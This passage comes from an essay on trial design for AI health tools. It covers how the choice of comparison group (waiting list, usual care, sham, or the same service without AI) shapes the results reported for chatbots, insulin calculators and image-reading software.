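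These trials also differ in how depressed their participants were and in how long they followed them, from four weeks to a year, so the table can't show how much of the shrinkage is due to the comparison group. The most direct evidence comes from the trial by Kuta's team, which assigned people from one population to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot did better than the questionnaires but not better than ChatGPT, so its success or failure would have depended on which comparison the team treated as the main one.

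Meinert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the effect of chatbots on depression at 0.64 standard deviations, while two others found 0.40 and 0.21. Such averages can combine trials against waiting lists with trials against other programs, and readers can't tell how much the comparison matters unless the analysts report the two kinds separately.

The most informative comparison is with the same service without the AI, but few teams have tried it. The adaptive insulin calculators ABC4D and PEPPER were compared with ordinary calculators that did the same job, and neither was significantly better. Trials of image reading can make this comparison with little extra effort, because a radiologist reading without the program is both usual care and the same service without AI. Several of those trials found a benefit, including the one on bone age. AI may therefore add more to reading images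 than to calculating doses or holding conversations, but the evidence comes from very different kinds of trial.

### Usual care and the decision to adopt

A clinic manager might reply that usual care is the only comparison that matters, because the manager has to choose between buying the program and carrying on as before. A trial against usual care measures the consequences of that choice, including any improvement patients feel because the app checks on them every day and not because of its AI. On this view, a trial against a sham program is useful to scientists but not to clinics, since no clinic would offer the sham.

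The argument supports using usual care as the comparison in the AI Consult trial in Kenya and in the trial of the insulin assistant, where the comparison group saw a clinician about as often as many patients with diabetes do. It is much weaker for a waiting list if patients outside a trial would be free to look for other help.

Usual care varies from place to place, so a manager can rely on a trial's result only if the clinic's own usual care resembles the trial's. That can be hard to judge, because articles often describe usual care in a single sentence. Usual care also changes over time. A person waiting for therapy today can use ChatGPT for free, so a trial from a few years ago may overstate what a new chatbot would add.

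Self-reported outcomes are another difficulty, because people who know they have the program may rate their mood as better than it is. A trial against usual care can't separate this effect from real relief. Giving the comparison group a plausible alternative reduces the problem, because both groups then have much the same reason to overrate their mood.

Managers also rarely choose between one program and nothing. In the invented example, the chatbot beats usual care by 2.5 points, and the same exercises without AI beat usual care by 2 points. If the simpler version costs a tenth as much, a trial that compared only the chatbot with usual care would lead the clinic to buy the wrong product. A trial with three groups, as in the ChatGPT study, can be useful to both managers and scientists. It would need thousands of people to detect a half-point difference between the two versions, but far fewer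 to show that the simpler one is at most two points worse.
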